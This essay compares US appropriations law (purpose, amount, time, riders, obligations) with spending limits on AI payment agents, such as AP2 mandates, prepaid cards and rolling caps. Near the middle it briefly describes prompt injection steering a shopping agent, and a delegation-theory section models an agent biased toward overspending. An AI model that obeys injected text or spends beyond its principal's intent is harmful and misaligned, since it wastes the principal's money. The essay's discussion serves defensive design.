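# Appropriations law as a model for spending limits on AI agents

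## What an appropriation does, and what its counterpart is for an AI agent

An appropriation is a legislature's legal permission to spend public money for a stated purpose, up to a stated amount, within a stated time. Legislatures set these limits in advance because agencies act every day, far faster than a legislature can vote. People who use AI agents have a smaller version of the same problem. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out the steps of a task. Since 2025, card companies, technology firms and start-ups have built ways for agents to buy goods, pay bills and move money without a person approving each transaction. The principal is the person or body whose money and authority the agent uses. The limits a principal sets in advance often resemble an appropriation, with a sum, a list of permitted sellers and an expiry date.

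An appropriation and an AI agent's spending limit are similar, but they are enforced differently. An agency that overspends breaks the law and answers for it later, whereas a payment system can refuse a transaction that would exceed the agent's limit.

In American federal practice, later enforcement can be slow and uncertain. Bagenstos, in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, says courts seldom enforce appropriations law. On this account, agencies have kept within their limits mostly because Congress writes a new spending bill every year and can punish an agency that ignored the last one. Bagenstos argues that this arrangement is now breaking down. The second Trump administration has withheld appropriated money on a massive scale, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, has found several violations. The legislators who write the spending bills have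 largely stayed passive.

The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Vaults for AI agent payments* describes a virtual card for AI agents whose amount, merchant and expiry date are fixed when it is issued. Rain, the US company that issues the card, checks all three when the seller requests payment, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Such a cap can be firmer than an appropriation for the same sum if the payment goes through the check and the check can verify what it is meant to enforce. The amount, payee and date are easy to verify, but it is much harder to determine whether a purchase served the principal's purpose, and no card network can do that at the time of sale.

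### How Congress permits spending

The American rule comes from the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, under which money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Stiff (2020), in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, notes that the clause appears among the Constitution's restraints on government rather than in its list of Congress's powers. In effect, officials may spend only where Congress has said they may, and they cannot infer permission from the absence of a ban. The framers could draw on English experience. Parliament claimed control of public funds in 1689 but continued to grant monarchs revenues for life, which gave them much less reason to return to Parliament for money.

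An appropriation gives an agency authority to commit the government to pay, and to draw on the Treasury when the bill arrives. Stiff cites an 1880 decision to the effect that Congress does not set aside a particular pile of coin.

Congress normally takes two steps. An authorising law creates an agency or programme and sets out what it may do, and an appropriation supplies the money. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, traces the formal separation to a House rule of 1837 and a Senate rule of 1850. Before the 1837 rule, the House had been discussing how long policy disputes were delaying its spending bills. Neither the Constitution nor any general statute requires two steps. A member may object to an appropriation that lacks an authorisation, but if nobody objects, or the chamber waives its rule, the agency can still spend the money. Such appropriations are common;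 Stiff reports an official estimate that Congress appropriated $332 billion in fiscal year 2020 in connection with 1,046 expired authorisations. A programme with legal authority but no appropriation has no money to spend.

An AI agent's permission to act is also separate from the money it has to act with. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent then finds a cheaper quote from a different seller and accepts it, the agent stays under its card limit but exceeds its purchasing authority, even though the price is lower. The payment will go through unless the card is also restricted to the named supplier.

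### Purpose, amount and time

GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004), a handbook that courts sometimes cite, defines the legal availability of an appropriation by purpose, time and amount. Each expense must meet the requirements for all three.

An appropriation can state its purpose and amount in very little text. The 2026 budget appendix on govinfo, the US government's publications site, proposes wording for the Access Board, a small federal agency. The opening words name the Board's necessary expenses, cite the section of the 1973 statute that authorises it, and set the amount at $9,955,000. The time limit can come from a strong presumption in American law that a provision in an appropriations act lasts only for that act's fiscal year. Bagenstos cites a federal appeals court that read a spending restriction as lasting one year even though Congress had put the word "hereafter"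 in it.

Congress can define an appropriation's purpose broadly or narrowly. In the nineteenth century, Saturno writes, the annual spending laws specified the details. As government grew, the details moved into the authorising laws, and appropriations became lump sums, single amounts for a broad purpose that the agency divides up itself. The Supreme Court has held that courts generally may not review how an agency allocates a lump sum. A narrow purpose can restrict spending in surprising ways. Bagenstos retells a 1924 ruling about the jail in Nome, Alaska. An older law let officials pay for Alaskan jails out of court fines and fees, and when these ran short the officials turned to a newer appropriation for repairs to United States jails in general. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, refused because the specific source ruled out using the general one, even though the general one plainly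 covered the building.

The requirements for amount and time are looser still, because Congress may appropriate an indefinite sum and may leave out the end date. According to Justia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), a lower court had objected that the Bureau could draw its funding indefinitely unless both chambers acted to stop it. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified public source for designated purposes. It follows that Congress limits amounts and dates because it wants the control, not because the Constitution requires it to.

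The principal of an AI agent does not have to set all three limits either. In its announcement, as reported by The Paypers, Rain describes a raw card number in an agent's hands as a standing permission with no limit on its use. In appropriations terms, that is a grant without a purpose, amount or date.

### Obligations and outlays

Public finance counts spending at two moments, obligation and outlay. The government incurs an obligation, a binding commitment to pay, when it takes the last step needed on its side to create a legal liability. Signing a grant agreement creates an obligation even if no money moves for a year. An outlay is the payment itself, which GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005) describes as the cheque, cash or electronic transfer that liquidates an obligation.

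The gap between obligations and payments can be very large. GAO's *Funding Status* (July 2026) tracked about $574.7 billion that the 2021 infrastructure law gave to four federal agencies. The agencies had obligated about 76 percent of it (roughly $437 billion) and had paid out about 54 percent of what they had obligated (roughly $236 billion), so they still owed about $200 billion. Less than a quarter of the money was still free, but anyone who looked only at payments would have thought that well over half was.

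An appropriation's expiry date usually limits when an agency can commit the money, and payments on those commitments can continue afterwards. Federal Budget IQ's *OBBBA Implementation and Implications* describes a recent example, a law of 4 July 2025 that let agencies make commitments until fiscal year 2029 and payments until 2034. These agencies included the Department of Homeland Security, with $191 billion.

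Agents produce the same gap between obligations and outlays on a small scale. If an agent signs its principal up for a twelve-month contract at $50 a month, the outlay on the first day is $50 and the obligation is $600. A limit that counts only payments will leave out the other $550 and so overstate how much the agent can still spend.

### What an agent spends, and what limits it

Agents cost money in two ways. In the first, the agent pays somebody for goods or services, by one of three routes:

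- A card. The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* describes virtual cards that a business can issue for one supplier payment or one advertising campaign, with limits by merchant category, amount, currency, geography and period.
- A payment token, which is a stand-in for the real card or account details that works only within a set scope.
- A wallet with money already in it. The Paypers' *Cashfree launches Cashfree Wallet for AI agent payments* reports on an Indian product in which the user sets, for each task, a budget, the size and number of payments, and how long the permission lasts. At its launch in November 2026 it could pay only bills.

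The second kind of spending is the cost of running the agent, which arises even if the agent buys nothing. Language models read and write text in small pieces, confusingly also called tokens, and model providers commonly charge by the token. The bill grows when an agent thinks for longer, retries a failed step or calls more tools. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records the view that an agent is worth deploying only where the value it generates exceeds its operating cost. Participants also expected early lawsuits over agents that incur large expenses while legitimately pursuing what the user asked for. A compute budget limits this second kind of spending by setting a maximum number of tokens or tool calls, a maximum running time, or a maximum model charge for a task. The two kinds overlap when an agent pays a small fee for each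 request it sends to an outside data service.

For purchases, the closest thing to the text of an appropriation is a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and on what conditions. The fullest public specification is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google led. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* separates a checkout mandate, which covers the items and goes to the merchant, from a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each has an "open" and a "closed" stage. A user who is present approves the final basket. If the user will be away, they sign an open mandate containing constraints, and the agent later signs a closed one for a particular purchase. The merchant compares the closed checkout mandate with the open one, and the payment companies do the same for the payment mandates.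 AP2 requires these checks to run in ordinary deterministic code, without a language model judging whether the purchase fits. If it does not fit, the merchant or payment companies return an error and the sale stops.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes an example of both stages. The open mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to one named merchant, refers to a linked checkout mandate, and expires after an hour. The agent closes it with a $199 payment thirteen seconds after it is created. The example has all three limits of an appropriation (amount, time, and purpose), though it limits purpose only through the merchant's name and the link to the checkout mandate.

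The $200 in that sample is a per-payment cap. AP2 also defines a cumulative cap, which it calls a budget, for mandates that the agent may use more than once. If *B* is the budget and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the payments in order, the *n*th payment passes only if

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *B*.

Under a per-payment cap of $100, twelve monthly payments could total $1,200, but a cumulative cap of $1,000 would stop them before they reached that amount. Enforcing the cumulative cap requires someone to keep an accurate running total, whereas the per-payment cap requires checking only the current payment.

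### The devices side by side

Most of the tools that legislatures use have some counterpart among these products, but few of the pairs match exactly.

| Public-finance device | What it does | Agent counterpart | Where the pair fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | Gives one amount for a broad purpose, which the agency divides | One limit on a whole wallet balance, or one compute budget for a task | An agency has an authorising statute to guide it; an agent may have only a brief instruction |
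| Line item | Gives an amount for one narrow object | A card for a single task, as in Rain's product | The card fixes the merchant, which is only a rough proxy for the object |
| Earmark | Directs money to a named purpose or recipient | A list of allowed payees, as in AP2 | An earmark tells the agency to spend; the list only lets the agent spend |
| Fiscal-year expiry | Ends the power to make new commitments | An expiry time on the card or mandate | Often minutes or days in place of a year |
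| Apportionment | Releases an appropriation in portions so that it lasts | A cap per week or month, or a limit on payment frequency | A frequency limit counts payments and ignores their size |
| Approval threshold | Sends larger payments to a more senior official | Holds larger payments until the principal approves | The principal may be away, and then the task waits |
| Audit | Examines spending afterwards | Signed mandates, receipts and activity logs | The log is of use only if somebody reads it |

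The mismatch in the earmark row applies to the whole comparison. An appropriation can require spending as well as permit it, and a federal statute limits the executive's power to withhold money that Congress has provided. A mandate does not require the agent to spend. If the agent finds nothing suitable, the mandate lapses and nobody has done anything wrong.

Prepaid products also differ from appropriations by being stricter in one respect. An agency has authority to draw on a Treasury that holds far more than the agency's share. Rain's customers must deposit funds in the vault before Rain will issue a card against them, so the balance limits spending even if the written rules would allow more.

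Public finance has the most to teach about audit. GAO's opinions do not bind the executive or the courts, but GAO has staff whose job is to investigate. In one review of earmarked projects, GAO examined obligations and outlays for a sample of 790 projects across 19 agencies. AP2 produces useful records for that kind of work, since its mandates and receipts together provide evidence of what the user approved and what each party saw. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues caution in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that courts and regulators have not yet tested such a trail.

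### Ceilings, approval thresholds and effective authority

A monetary limit can be either a ceiling or an approval threshold, and people who set one often want the other. A ceiling is the most that may be spent in total under a grant of spending authority, so it bounds the loss. An approval threshold is the size of a single payment above which someone other than the agent must decide, and it does not limit total spending.

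Rain's illustration has both. A bakery owner puts $5,000 into a vault, lets the agent pay only suppliers, and requires approval above $1,500. Supplier purchases of $640 and $800 go through. A $2,400 equipment purchase waits for the owner. The stated reason is that equipment falls outside the rules, although the price alone would have required approval.

The owner's worst-case exposure, meaning the most the agent can commit before anyone else has to act, is the full $5,000 balance, not the $1,500 threshold. The agent could make three supplier payments of $1,500 and one of $500 without the owner hearing of any of them in advance. Lowering the threshold to $300 would bring many more decisions back to the owner but leave the exposure at $5,000. Raising the balance to $50,000 would multiply the possible loss by ten, even though the largest purchase the agent could make alone would still be $1,500.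 An agent with a threshold but no ceiling has no limit on its total spending.

Whether a spending maximum is a hard limit or an approval threshold also depends on what happens after a refusal. The Clifford Chance roundtable raised the case of a user who sets a maximum of £200 and whose agent finds the product for £202. Under AP2 the payment fails the check, but the merchant or the payment side can respond with an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person. The £200 then works as an approval threshold, whereas it would have been a hard limit if the sale had ended with the failed check.

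Both jobs concern what might be called the agent's effective authority, meaning what it can bring about without a further decision by a person. Money is only a partial measure of this authority. For the same reason, political scientists who score how much discretion statutes grant count spending limits as one constraint among several. The roundtable contrasted two instructions, to pay for a train if the user boards one and to find the user the best price. If both agents have a limit of £50, the possible loss is the same, but the first has almost nothing to decide, while the second chooses the seller and the product and judges what "best" means. In AP2's mode for a user who is present and approves each finished basket, the agent has no effective authority to pay, even if it does all the searching.

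Finance chiefs appear to limit AI agents by the type of decision. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* reports a survey in which 52 percent of chief financial officers would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity or to the timing of payments. Fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets, which need not increase total spending.

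## Writing the grant: what the money is for, how much, and until when

The wording of a grant determines how much discretion the agent has, and Congress has used both very narrow and very broad wording. In 1896 it directed the Secretary of the Treasury to pay $148 to George H. Lott, a citizen of Mississippi. GAO notes in its 2017 chapter on purpose that the money could be used for that payment and nothing else. An agency that had already paid the person from its own funds could not use such an appropriation to reimburse itself. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, in contrast, receives a single appropriation for its "necessary expenses" and decides, within limits, what those are. Most people who give an agent money want something in between, and they have to decide separately how much discretion to allow over the purpose, the amount and the time.

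### What the money is for

The Purpose Statute, the American rule on what appropriations may be used for, dates from 1809. Its current version in the U.S. Code, *§ 1301. Application*, requires that appropriations "shall be applied only to the objects for which the appropriations were made", unless another law provides otherwise. GAO starts from the ordinary meaning of an appropriation's words. An appropriation for the "replacement" of state roads near a federal dam project would cover restoring the damaged roads but not widening them. An agency may not depart from the wording even to save the government money. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration could build its own access roads but could not share the cost of improving county roads, although that would have been much cheaper.

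No act can list every item an agency will need, so GAO reads an appropriation as also covering the expenses that go with its object. Under this necessary-expense test, an expense has to pass three steps:

1. It contributes directly to the purpose of the appropriation.
2. No law prohibits it.
3. No other appropriation or funding scheme provides for it. (The repairs to the jail in Nome failed here.)

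An expense can be "necessary" even if the agency could have managed without it. Money for a monument at George Washington's birthplace also paid for an iron fence around it, and money to buy bison for food covered the slaughtering. But the expense must be more than desirable or even important. The Department of Housing and Urban Development could not pay to take part in a trade exhibition in the Soviet Union, because the main aim was to promote business for American companies. Within these bounds, GAO gives agencies a good deal of room. It asks whether a choice falls within the agency's legitimate range of discretion, not whether GAO would have made the same choice. On that basis, it let the Capitol Police pay overtime for 14 traffic checkpoints, about $1.5 million every pay period, from an emergency fund meant for purposes such as national security.

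The answer also depends on which appropriation the agency wants to charge. In May 2000 GAO found that the housing department had no authority to use its appropriations for a gun buyback. In August it found that the department's inspector general, who had separate money and a mission to fight violent crime in public housing, could pay for one. Views of what is necessary also change over time. GAO decided in 2004 that an agency could buy kitchen appliances for its staff to use at work, and in 2014 that the Commerce Department could not buy its staff disposable plates. GAO has never reduced the test to a formula, and it thinks the differences among agencies would almost certainly make one unworkable.

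An agent's principal faces the same test on a smaller scale. Suppose a laboratory lets an agent buy supplies for one experiment. Pipette tips pass easily. A freezer might well help the experiment, but if the laboratory has a separate equipment budget, the freezer fails at the third step. Software can check for such a budget, and it can handle the second step if the laboratory keeps a list of forbidden items. The first step requires someone to judge whether the purchase helps the experiment. If GAO has not turned that judgement into a formula, a laboratory is unlikely to write one that a payment company can run.

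### One sum or many lines

A lump sum is the broadest way to state a purpose, and *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) shows how much control the giver gives up. The Indian Health Service, which had roughly 12,000 employees and more than 500 health care facilities by the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, received one annual sum for all its work. From 1978 to 1985 it ran the Indian Children's Program for disabled Native American children in the southwestern states. Congress had never specifically authorised or required the programme (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013, *Lincoln v. Vigil*). In 1985 the Service closed it and moved the resources to a similar national programme.

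Children who had been eligible for the services sued and lost. The Court held that judges could not review the decision to move the money, because a lump sum is meant to let an agency adapt as circumstances change. The Service still had to keep within the purposes the law allowed. Congress could have protected the programme by giving it its own line in the appropriation, but had not.

A line item would have taken that choice away from the Service, but line items also rule out some sensible choices. In 1905, an appropriation to install a generating plant in the Baltimore customhouse did not cover installing it in a nearby post office, even though the plant would have served both buildings and lowered their running costs.

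The laboratory has the same choice. If it names the exact gloves it wants, the agent has to ask for new approval whenever they are out of stock. If it grants one sum for "supplies", the agent can switch to another brand, but it can also spend all the money on other supplies and buy no gloves. Narrow wording suits purchases that the principal can describe completely in advance. For the rest, a lump sum with a low ceiling is usually more practical than a long list of line items that somebody must keep amending.

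### Forbidding a use

Congress can also leave the grant broad and forbid particular uses of it. Such a provision in an appropriations act is commonly called a rider. *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021) discusses several. One barred the Justice Department from using its money to stop certain states from implementing their medical marijuana laws. Another barred the Commerce Department from using its money to issue permits to fishing vessels that used spotter planes to find Atlantic bluefin tuna. Congress sometimes puts such a ban into permanent law instead. In 2018, for example, the EGO Act prohibited the use of federal funds for portraits.

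A rider restricts the use of money but usually leaves other legal duties unchanged. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, directed the government to make certain payments to insurers. Congress later barred the use of appropriated funds for those payments, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the government still owed the money. Similarly, if the laboratory blocked a supplier on its agent's card after the agent had placed an order, the payment would fail, but the laboratory might still owe for the goods.

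Courts usually read a rider attached to one paragraph of an appropriations act as limiting only the matter in that paragraph. Congress can broaden a ban with the phrase "this or any other act", which GAO reads as covering other money for the same fiscal year but not for later years. A ban in one payment mandate likewise doesn't limit a second mandate or a card that the agent also holds, so a principal who wants the ban to cover all of the agent's spending has to repeat it for each one.

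AP2 has no built-in rider, since the purpose limits defined in version 0.2 only list the merchants, payees, items and payment methods the agent may use. A developer can add a new kind of limit by giving it a unique name, a data format and a procedure for evaluating it, but every company that checks the mandate would then have to support it. With a list of three permitted suppliers, the laboratory has little need for a rider, because the list already excludes everyone else. A rider is more useful with a broad grant, but it blocks only the purchases its author thought to prohibit. A ban on gift cards, for example, does not stop the agent from buying store credit.

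### Guidance in reports and in prompts

Congressional committees often put more detailed spending directions in reports and explanatory statements than in the act itself. They may divide a lump sum among programmes or tell an agency to study something. Agencies usually follow these directions because the same committees write the next year's funding. But the two chambers do not vote on the reports and the President does not sign them, so a report on its own has no legal force. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* the Supreme Court took the same view of committee statements about how an agency should spend a lump sum.

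Stiff describes two failed attempts to enforce directions in explanatory statements in court. In 2013 Congress gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had implemented the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The explanatory statement directed the FBI to consider any new evidence and report its findings to the committees. Plaintiffs sued, alleging that the FBI had left out some of that evidence. They lost because the act paid for a review but did not require a report. A contractor that ran a Job Corps training centre for the Labor Department brought the second case. The explanatory statement had directed the department to give "due consideration" to high-performing incumbents, but the department reserved the next contract for small businesses, which excluded the contractor. The court dismissed the contractor's claims.

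In January 2008 President George W. Bush ordered agencies not to spend money on the basis of earmarks that appeared only in committee reports or letters from members of Congress. The order, which is reprinted in the U.S. Code beneath the Purpose Statute, allowed such spending if a law required it or the agency itself had found the project worthwhile.

An instruction in an agent's prompt has roughly the standing of a committee report. If the laboratory writes "prefer suppliers that deliver the next day", the agent will usually comply, but the payment still goes through if it doesn't. Prompts are arguably weaker than reports, because text the agent reads while shopping can override them. AP2's security section assumes that developers cannot reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. It therefore treats every language model in the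 system as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. An agency that ignores a committee report also has to face the committee again the following year, while an agent on a single task has no comparable reason to comply.

Congress can make report language binding by referring to it in the act. In 2008 GAO accepted as binding limits that appeared only in an explanatory statement, because the act clearly incorporated them, the text already existed when the act passed, and readers could identify it with certainty. Lawyers have used this device, called incorporation by reference, since at least 1607, when an English court let a will dispose of annuities described only in other papers.

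AP2 has a close equivalent. A payment mandate can include a hash of the checkout mandate, a short string computed from that document's contents. If anyone changes the document, the hash no longer matches. This lets the payment companies confirm that a payment belongs to a particular set of shopping conditions without reading those conditions. In practice, the laboratory should put the conditions that must hold in the mandate and leave preferences in the prompt.

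### How a payment mandate states a purpose

The names of AP2's mandates have changed since Google announced the protocol in September 2025. *Agents of Commerce*, an article on the original design, describes an intent mandate with the user's rules for the purchase (such as price, timing and item attributes), a cart mandate for the finished order, and a payment mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has only the checkout mandate and the payment mandate. The open mandates now hold the rules that were in the intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate replaces the cart mandate.

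Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, and published version 0.2 at the same time. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, its payments group will evaluate AP2 and develop it further, together with a Mastercard framework called Verifiable Intent, so the details may well change again.

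Under AP2, the shopping agent drafts its own grant by working out what the user wants and assembling the text of the mandates. The user then reads the text and approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without a language model. Federal agencies are in a similar position, since the President's budget proposes wording for their appropriations. Congress has staff who rewrite that wording, but a user in a hurry may just approve what appears on the screen. If the agent drafted the grant too broadly, every later check will enforce the broad version.

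A checkout mandate can state a purpose in two ways, by merchant and by item. AP2 illustrates the item list with an order for shoes and socks. The user will accept either a red or a blue pair of shoes, quantity one, and one particular pair of socks. The merchant's software has to match each thing in the basket to one requirement, using nothing twice. AP2 suggests treating this as a network-flow problem:

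- Each requirement can send out as many units as the user asked for, here one pair of shoes and one pair of socks.
- Each item in the basket can take in as many units as the basket contains.
- Units can flow only from a requirement to an item that satisfies it.

The basket passes if the largest possible flow equals both the number of units required and the number of units in the basket. Red shoes with the socks give a flow of two, which matches the two units required and the two in the basket, so the sale goes ahead. Red shoes with blue shoes give a flow of only one, because both pairs can only fill the single shoe requirement, so the basket fails. If the agent adds an extra item, such as a hat, to a correct basket, the flow is still two but the basket holds three units, so it fails the second comparison.

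The closed payment mandate is then the basis for a payment token, the limited stand-in for the user's card. The credential provider, AP2's term for the company that holds the card details, checks the mandate before it releases a token. The merchant's payment processor must check that the token fits this particular checkout. One way to do that is to put the closed mandate inside the token, which then carries the payee, the exact amount, and the mandate's expiry time if it has one. If the processor makes this check, a thief who steals the token cannot use it at another shop.

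### Which purposes a machine can check

AP2's checks compare identifiers, quantities, amounts and dates. The documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if someone, probably the agent, first turns the phrase into a list of acceptable seats or ticket types.

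| Instruction | What software can compare | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from these three suppliers | The payee, against the list | Whether the supplier suits this order |
| Buy two boxes of these gloves | The item number and quantity | Whether the gloves that arrive match the item number |
| Buy good seats for under $1,000 | The price | Whether the seats are good |
| Buy what the experiment needs | Nothing directly | The whole question |

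Every restriction in the table still allows some purchases outside the grant's purpose. A supplier list allows many, because a large scientific supplier may also sell office furniture and coffee. An item list is much tighter, but it depends on the merchant's catalogue and on the merchant's honesty, because the merchant checks the basket against the user's conditions and makes money if it passes. A careful merchant can ask the user to return and confirm when the request does not name a specific product.

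Under AP2, an agent can still choose badly within its limits. If malicious text steers a shopping agent towards a poor product, AP2 relies on the merchant's signature to prove what the merchant offered and on the mandate to limit the loss. It does not check whether the purchase is necessary or good value, or whether the agent's reasons are honest, so somebody has to review these before or after the purchase.

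### How much

Under the U.S. Code, the total amount of an appropriation act is the sum of the specific amounts in its paragraphs, unless a law specifically provides otherwise. An agent's principal has to do the same addition largely unaided, because AP2's budget limit counts only the payments made under one mandate. A person who signs four mandates with budgets of $5,000 each has granted $20,000.

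Spending more than the amount granted also violates the limit on purpose. According to an 1897 decision that GAO cites, an officer who overspends an appropriation must have used either his own money or money that Congress provided for something else. Likewise, if an agent drawing on a laboratory's shared account overspends on supplies by $700, the laboratory has $700 less for its other work.

Adding payees can also raise the total an agent may spend, because some systems let a principal set a separate cap for each one. An agent that may pay each of five suppliers $1,000 a month can spend $5,000 a month, and adding a sixth supplier raises that to $6,000 even though no cap has changed. To prevent this, the payments company Dakota's rules for agent mandates require a user who adds a payee to also have a limit across all payees, on either the total amount or the number of payments. Dakota treats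 replacing a payee as adding one, because the new payee starts with nothing spent. Users can always remove a payee, since that can only lower the total.

A limit on the number of payments caps total spending only if the size of each payment is also limited. The principal can choose which limits to combine, but at least one limit, or product of limits, has to cover everything the agent may spend.

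### Until when

An annual appropriation expires by default. Under the U.S. Code, an appropriation in an annual act remains available after its year only if the act expressly provides for it, or if the money is for rivers and harbours, lighthouses, public buildings, or the pay of the Navy and Marine Corps. AP2 has the opposite default because its expiry field is optional, though it recommends the shortest life that will let the agent finish its task. Leaving the field blank creates the equivalent of what GAO calls a no-year appropriation.

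The difference between obligations and outlays matters here too, because a closed payment mandate can specify a later payment date. An agent could complete a mandate on its last valid day for a payment that goes out two weeks later. AP2 has a separate limit for the execution date, with an earliest and a latest day. A principal who wants to control both when the agent can commit the money and when the money moves has to set both the expiry time and the execution date limit.

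A spender can get around an expiry date by stocking up just before it. Federal law limits this through the bona fide needs rule, which lets an agency charge a year's appropriation only for a genuine need of that year. An agency that buys paper in September to last through the following year generally breaks the rule, even though it places the order before the money expires. An agency may still top up its normal stock, or order early when delivery takes a long time.

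Payment mandates have no such rule. On the last day of its grant, the laboratory's agent could spend all the remaining money on chemicals for an unapproved experiment and still pass every date check. Agencies are similarly tempted to spend what remains at the end of each fiscal year. The laboratory could require delivery before the grant ends or limit the quantity of each item, and software could check either condition. But these conditions are only proxies for whether the laboratory needed the chemicals during the 90 days.

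### The laboratory's grant

Suppose the laboratory settles on these limits:

- $500 per payment
- at most 10 payments a day
- $5,000 per calendar month
- an expiry date after 90 days, from 1 January to 31 March in an ordinary year

Without the monthly cap, the worst-case exposure is

$500 × 10 × 90 = $450,000.

With the monthly cap, it is

$5,000 × 3 = $15,000.

The monthly cap removes about 97 percent of the exposure. Without it, an agent limited to $500 per payment and ten payments a day could spend $5,000 every day. The per-payment cap would not even stop the agent from buying a $900 instrument in two payments, unless an aggregation rule counts them as one purchase.

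The $15,000 exposure depends on the start date. If the same 90 days start on 15 January, they end on 14 April and fall in four calendar months. The agent then has four monthly allowances, and the exposure rises to $20,000 without any change to the limits.

A calendar month is a fixed window, meaning that the count returns to zero on a set date. Under a cap of $5,000 a month, the agent could make ten payments of $500 on 31 January and ten more on 1 February, spending $10,000 in two days. Because the daily count also resets at midnight, all twenty payments could fall within a few minutes. In a non-leap year, the 30 days from 31 January through 1 March include parts of three calendar months, so the agent could spend the entire $15,000 in that time.

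A rolling window avoids this by moving forward with each payment. Under a rolling 30-day cap of $5,000, a payment is allowed only if it keeps the total for that day and the previous 29 days at or below the cap. An agent that spends $5,000 on 31 January can spend nothing more until 2 March. It can still spend at most $15,000 in any 90-day period, whatever the start date, because the period divides into three 30-day blocks.

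The table compares the options. Every row also includes the limits of $500 per payment and ten payments a day.

| Additional limit | Most in two days | Most in any 30 days | Most in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| $5,000 per calendar month, starting 1 January | $10,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $5,000 per calendar month, starting 15 January | $10,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
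| $5,000 per rolling 30 days | $5,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| One budget of $15,000 for the whole period | $10,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

A single $15,000 budget has the same total as the best of the monthly caps, but the agent could spend it all in three days. If the laboratory is worried about a fault going unnoticed over a weekend, the two-day column matters more than the total.

Rolling windows take more work to run because the system must keep the date and amount of every payment in the last 30 days, whereas a fixed window needs only one running total. People also find fixed windows easier to follow, because these windows line up with monthly accounts. Dakota reports an agent's spending for each window, both by payee and across all payees, so that the agent can check what remains before it schedules a payment. Otherwise the agent may find out only on the due date, days later, that the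 payment is over budget. The laboratory could also keep the calendar month and add a cap of $1,000 a day, which would cut the two-day maximum to $2,000 and leave the 90-day total at $15,000.

The laboratory cannot express its grant as a single mandate using the limits defined in version 0.2 of AP2. An AP2 budget covers the whole life of a mandate and does not reset each month. The "daily" setting for repeat payments spaces them a day apart, so it allows one payment a day, not ten. The nearest equivalent is three payment mandates, one for each month, each with a $500 maximum per payment, a $5,000 budget and execution dates within its month. The laboratory could sign all three at the start. It would lose the limit of ten payments a day, but this would not put more money at risk, since ten payments of $500 could already use up the month's budget in one day.

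The item list is harder to keep, because AP2 checks items against one complete basket and does not support spreading a list over several orders. The laboratory could not sign one shopping list for the quarter and let the agent buy from it as needs arose. It would have to sign a new checkout mandate for each order, or drop the item list and limit only the suppliers.

The laboratory would also have to be careful about units. AP2 defines payment amounts in cents, so 19900 means $199. But its sample budget is 1000.00, and the definition of the budget field does not specify cents or dollars. If the laboratory enters 5000 to mean dollars and the payment company's software interprets it as cents, the agent can spend only $50 a month. If the laboratory enters 500000 to mean cents and the software interprets it as dollars, the monthly cap is $500,000 instead of $5,000.

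## How tight the cap should be

If a limit such as the laboratory's $15,000 is too low, the agent has to pass up purchases that it correctly judges to be worthwhile. If the limit is too high, the principal loses more whenever the agent misjudges a purchase or pursues something the principal does not want. Economists have studied this tradeoff as a delegation problem since the 1970s, and researchers have tested parts of the theory on government buyers.

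### Why a cap suits an agent that wants to spend more

Delegation theory, which goes back to work by the economist Bengt Holmström in 1977 and 1984, starts from an agent that knows something the principal does not, such as how much money a job needs. The agent is also biased, meaning it would choose a different amount from the one the principal would choose with the same knowledge. The principal cannot reward or fine the agent for its choice, and can only commit in advance to a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks its favourite.

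*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the principal does best by letting the agent choose any amount between two limits. The conditions hold when the preferences of the two sides are close enough. If the agent always wants to spend more than the principal does, the lower limit is unnecessary, leaving only a cap. The paper assumes that the principal can't use rewards to influence the agent's choice, which fits an AI agent rather well, since it has no salary to raise or cut.

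Suppose the right amount for a job is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the agent always tries to spend $200 more than the right amount. Let the principal's loss be the square of the error, so that a $200 error is four times as bad as a $100 error. Without a cap, the agent always overspends by $200, so the loss is 40,000 on every job.

Under a cap of *C*, the agent spends what it likes up to *C*. The cap therefore binds only when the right amount is above *C* − 200. The best cap equals the average right amount over the jobs on which it binds, because any other figure would be too high or too low for those jobs taken together. That average is halfway between *C* − 200 and 1,000, so

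*C* = (*C* − 200 + 1,000) / 2, which gives *C* = 800.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No cap | 40,000 |
| Cap of $900 | 31,000 |
| Cap of $800 | 29,333 |
| Cap of $600 | 40,000 |
| Cap of $500 | 56,333 |
| Exactly $500 on every job | 83,333 |

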